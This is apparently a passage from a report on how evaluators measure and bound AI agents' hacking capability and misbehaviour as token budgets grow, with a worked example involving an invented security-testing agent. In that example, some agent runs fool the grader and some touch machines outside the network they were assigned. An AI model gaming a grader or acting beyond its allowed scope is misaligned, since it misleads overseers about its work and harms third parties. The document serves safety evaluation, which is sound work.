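The forecast is an average over tasks and may poorly predict success on any one of them. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed to succeed at a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on one task therefore tends to rise steeply over a narrow range of budgets. The overall curve is smooth because this rise happens at different budgets for different tasks. An increase from 30% to 48% could mean that 18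 tasks in every 100 go from almost never solved to almost always solved, while the rest hardly change. An attacker with one target might then have a chance of success near 0% or near 100%, and rarely near 48%.

The evaluator can use the length of the unsolved tasks to check the forecast. Suppose the longest tasks solved at 50 million tokens take a person 10 hours, and the unsolved ones all take 40 hours. By AISI's relation between human time and tokens, tasks four times as long need about 2.6 to 4 times as many tokens. The curve might jump between 130 million and 200 million tokens, if the model has the necessary skills. If the unsolved tasks would each take a person a year, the curve is more likely to stay flat up to 500 million.

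### Cheaper ways to estimate expensive results

AISI is working on two ways to avoid blind extrapolation. One is to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the number of tasks a model solves has stopped rising. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks with 20 million tokens, 61 with 40 million and 61 with 80 million, 40 million is probably enough for that model on those tasks. A newer model would need its own check. For AISI's short hacking tests, the minimum may well be above 50 million tokens, since every model's success rate was still rising at that budget.

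AISI also aims to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but still lists whether this is feasible as an open question. Jorgensen and colleagues provide encouraging but limited evidence. They fitted a statistical model to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, which was enough to tell successive generations of AI models apart. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run.

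But ranking models is easier than forecasting their scores. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from limited data and older models. An upper bound has to cover those successes, so a fit to limited data could help an evaluator decide which models need an expensive test, but it can't yet replace the test.

Forecasts for repeated attempts are further along, because researchers have compared them with thousands of real attempts. They don't transfer to longer runs, which Jorgensen and colleagues found scale differently. Kazdan and colleagues found that an earlier method of fitting task difficulties gave sensible-looking curves but consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts, so an evaluator using it would have set the upper bound too low. They had 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not check their own method's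 predictions about success rates much below 1 in 10,000.

An evaluator can also save money by repeating tasks less often when the answer is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, which included mathematics problems, science questions and writing tasks, the tool cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The savings depend on how many runs the evaluator had planned, so agent tests with five runs per task would save less. The tool asks for more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. This matters because a long series of failures can look like a stable estimate just before the first success.

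### Cost per success

A dollar cost can be easier to interpret than a success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. In one of its hacking challenges, involving misused cryptography, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs. But each run cost $3.81, so the cost per success was $224, which many criminals could afford.

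This is an average, and an unlucky actor would need to spend more. Someone with exactly $224 could pay for about 59 runs and would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance would take about 175 runs and $670.

The cost per success is also very uncertain when successes are rare. In Irregular's second example, an attack that spread through a network, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, so each success cost $965 on average. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce about that rate. If so, the 95% interval for the cost per success would run from about $190 to $38,000.

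The cost per success also depends on where the evaluator sets the cap. Successful runs in the second example cost $7.15 on average, so most of the money went on failed runs that continued up to the 1,000-turn limit. If every success had come within the first $10, a $10 cap would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to about $240.

The next table applies the metric to the extrapolated curve, at a price of 85 cents per million tokens. The calculation assumes that the straight line holds at every budget and that a run stops when it succeeds.

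| Token cap | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3% | $1.27 | $46 |
| 3 million | 8% | $2.47 | $30 |
| 10 million | 17% | $7.60 | $43 |
| 50 million | 30% | $33 | $110 |
| 500 million | 48% | $254 | $531 |

With a very low token cap, the actor pays for many runs that stop before they can succeed. Raising the cap a little lets some of those runs succeed, so the cost per success falls. Beyond about 3 million tokens, the cost per success rises again because more of the money goes to runs that are stuck or attempting something the model can't do. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult hacking challenges.

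The minimum is a sensible stopping point for an attacker who doesn't care which targets they compromise. With $10,000 and plenty of targets, a criminal could expect about 330 successes by stopping each run at 3 million tokens, but only about 19 by letting runs continue to 500 million. Irregular argues that the metric suits this kind of attacker, who can try many systems, fail without consequences and try again.

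That stopping point is wrong for someone who needs one particular success. If the target is among the 92% of tasks that the agent can't solve with 3 million tokens, hundreds of cheap runs may all fail, while a single run of 500 million tokens might work. An intelligence agency might be willing to pay $425 for that run. For such an actor, the evaluator should test the largest budget it would spend, even if the cost per success is very high. Irregular adds that an attacker whose failures would alert the defenders cares more about succeeding within a few attempts than about cost.

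When every run of a task fails, the evaluator can't calculate a cost per success but can still put a lower limit on it. After n failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least about n/3 times the cost of a run, or a third of the total spent. The lower limit is about $3,300 if the evaluator spent $10,000 on failed runs, but only 67 cents if they spent $2. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, including any money spent helping the model. The limit applies only to more runs of the same kind, so a single longer run might still succeed.

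### Budgets beyond those used in training

A curve may also change shape at a point that outside evaluators can't see. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes scaling up to the amount of computation a model used per task in training from scaling beyond it. If a model was trained on tasks that each took up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning, extra tokens might help only up to about that number, as Tillman thinks was true of early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Or performance might keep improving with a million tokens or even a billion, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Tillman believes that AI companies began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains.

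Tillman measures from a threshold N so that a few unusually large training tasks don't distort the definition. N is chosen so that 99% of the training computation went to tasks that each used at most N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain extrapolated from the curve below N.

In the worked extrapolation, suppose N is 50 million tokens. If the ceiling is twice N, the success rate reaches about 35% at 100 million tokens and stops rising. If there is no ceiling but the slope is 0.5, the model makes half the predicted gain and reaches 39% at 500 million tokens. If there is no ceiling and the slope is 1, it reaches the predicted 48%.

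An outside evaluator usually doesn't know N, so the same straight line up to 50 million tokens can support very different conclusions. If N is 5 million, the model has improved steadily up to ten times its training budget, which is some reason to expect further improvement. If N is 500 million, the test has not reached N, so the evaluator has no evidence about what happens beyond it. Tillman concludes that compute extrapolation makes evaluations of dangerous capabilities much harder.

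Evaluators should ask developers for N, or at least whether it is above or below the test's largest budget. A developer that won't share the number could run a few tests at budgets above and below N and report whether the slope changes. If the developer does neither, evaluators should not treat an older model's plateau as evidence about a newer one, since the older model's training may have caused the plateau.

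### A separate bound on misbehaviour

A bound on capability doesn't provide a bound on misbehaviour. Evaluators can often measure how capability changes with budget and extrapolate cautiously. There is no comparable curve for unsanctioned strategies, which could become more or less frequent with a larger budget.

The two bounds also need different set-ups. For capability, the evaluator should use the strongest scaffold the actor might have and usually switch off refusals. For misbehaviour in ordinary use, the scaffold, instructions and monitoring should match those that customers will have. Runs from one set-up can count towards both bounds only if the two set-ups are similar enough.

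Before paying for a misbehaviour test, the evaluator can calculate how much a clean result would prove. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this the evidential ceiling: the largest factor by which one affordable result can change the odds that a system has an elevated risk. If an agent misbehaves in a share q₁ of runs when the risk is elevated and q₀ when it is acceptable, n clean runs multiply the odds of elevated risk by

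((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

Suppose an acceptable rate is 1 run in 10,000. If an elevated rate is 1 in 100, then 300 clean runs cut the odds that the rate is elevated about 20-fold, which is strong evidence. If an elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, the same 300 runs cut those odds by only about a quarter. An evaluator worried about the lower rate needs either thousands of runs or another kind of evidence, such as live monitoring.

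### A worked decision

Suppose a company sells an agent that looks for security holes in its customers' own networks. The company worries that criminals will use the agent too, and has promised extra safeguards if a criminal group could use it to break into more than half of the group's targets.

The group attacks many small firms and will spend up to $425 on each, which buys 500 million tokens at 85 cents per million. It gets one attempt per firm, because a failed break-in alerts the victim.

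In the sweep, the evaluator runs the agent once on each of 200 simulated networks, capping each run at 50 million tokens. At an average of $33 per run, this costs about $6,600. The grader accepts 66 runs, but reviewers find that six of them only fooled the grader, leaving 60 genuine successes, or 30%.

Continuing all 140 unsuccessful runs to 500 million tokens would bring the total cost to over $50,000. The evaluator instead picks 40 of them at random and continues those, for about $13,000. Six succeed, or 15%. The estimated success rate at 500 million tokens is therefore

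30% + 70% × 15% = 40.5%

The 95% upper limit, allowing for chance in both stages, is about 48%, the same as the straight-line forecast. The curve therefore probably flattened somewhat, although six successes are too few to be sure. More importantly, the evaluator now has a measurement at the actor's budget instead of a forecast.

The evaluator adds a margin because criminals might build a better scaffold and prices might fall. It allows one doubling of the effective budget for each. The gain from 50 million to 500 million tokens was about 3.2 points per doubling, but the evaluator cautiously uses the earlier rate of 5.4 points. Two doublings therefore add about 11 points and raise the bound to 59%.

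The company should add the safeguards because the capability bound, including the margin, is above half, although the best estimate is about 40% and the statistical upper limit is below half. If the evaluator had stopped at 50 million tokens and reported 30%, the company would probably have decided that it didn't need the safeguards. With a second attempt per firm, the chance of at least one success could be as high as 83%.

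Because the customers use the same scaffold, the evaluator can also check the same runs for misbehaviour, in this case whether the agent touches machines outside the network it was told to test. None of the 200 runs did this in their first 50 million tokens, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the rate. Two of the 40 longer runs did it later, which gives an upper limit of about 15% for the longer runs, or roughly 10% of all jobs if the company allows 500 million tokens per job.

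The agent didn't necessarily become more inclined to break the rules. The longer runs used about 16 billion tokens beyond the first 50 million each, so the violation rate over those tokens was about 0.012% per million. At the same rate, the 7.8 billion tokens in the first stage would produce about one violation on average, with a 38% chance of none.

Until it has tested more long runs, the company could cap customers' jobs at 50 million tokens, where its upper bound on misbehaviour is 1.5%. It still needs the safeguards, because the cap would do less to restrain criminals, who could start a new job with notes from the last one.

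### A reporting template

The table lists what a report should contain, filled in for the invented test. The upper limits are at the 95% level.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A group spending $425 per firm, with one attempt, would break into at most 59% of networks like these |
| Assumptions | The model was trying, and real defences are no weaker than the simulated ones |
| Limits and units | 50 million total tokens per run, counting re-reading; 500 million in 40 runs; no turn or time limit |
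| Success curve | 30% at 50 million tokens (upper limit 35%); 40% at 500 million (upper limit 48%) |
| Slope at the cap | 3.2 points per doubling from 50 million to 500 million tokens, based on six late successes |
| Attempts and feedback | One run per network; the agent could see when it had broken in |
| Cheating | Counted as failure; counting it as success gives 33% at 50 million tokens |
| Violations per run | 0 of 200 up to 50 million tokens; 2 of 40 after that |
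| Violations per million tokens | 0 up to 50 million tokens (upper limit 0.04%); 0.012% after that |
| Margin | One doubling for a better scaffold and one for lower prices; none for misbehaviour |
| Retest | When the price falls below 42 cents per million tokens, a new scaffold halves the tokens needed, the model changes, or three months pass |

The slope in the table covers the whole tenfold increase. If there are enough late successes, the evaluator should report the gain over the last doubling instead. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend stating whether gains come from solving new tasks, succeeding more reliably or using fewer tokens. The invented test can't separate these, because it included only one run per network.

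The three-month limit comes from Roodman's estimate that the cost of a given result falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs halve in a little over three months, which would use up the doubling allowed for lower prices. A company that controls its own agent's price could reasonably wait longer if it also watches for better scaffolds. Reporting tokens alongside dollars, as Irregular suggests, lets readers update the cost when prices change.
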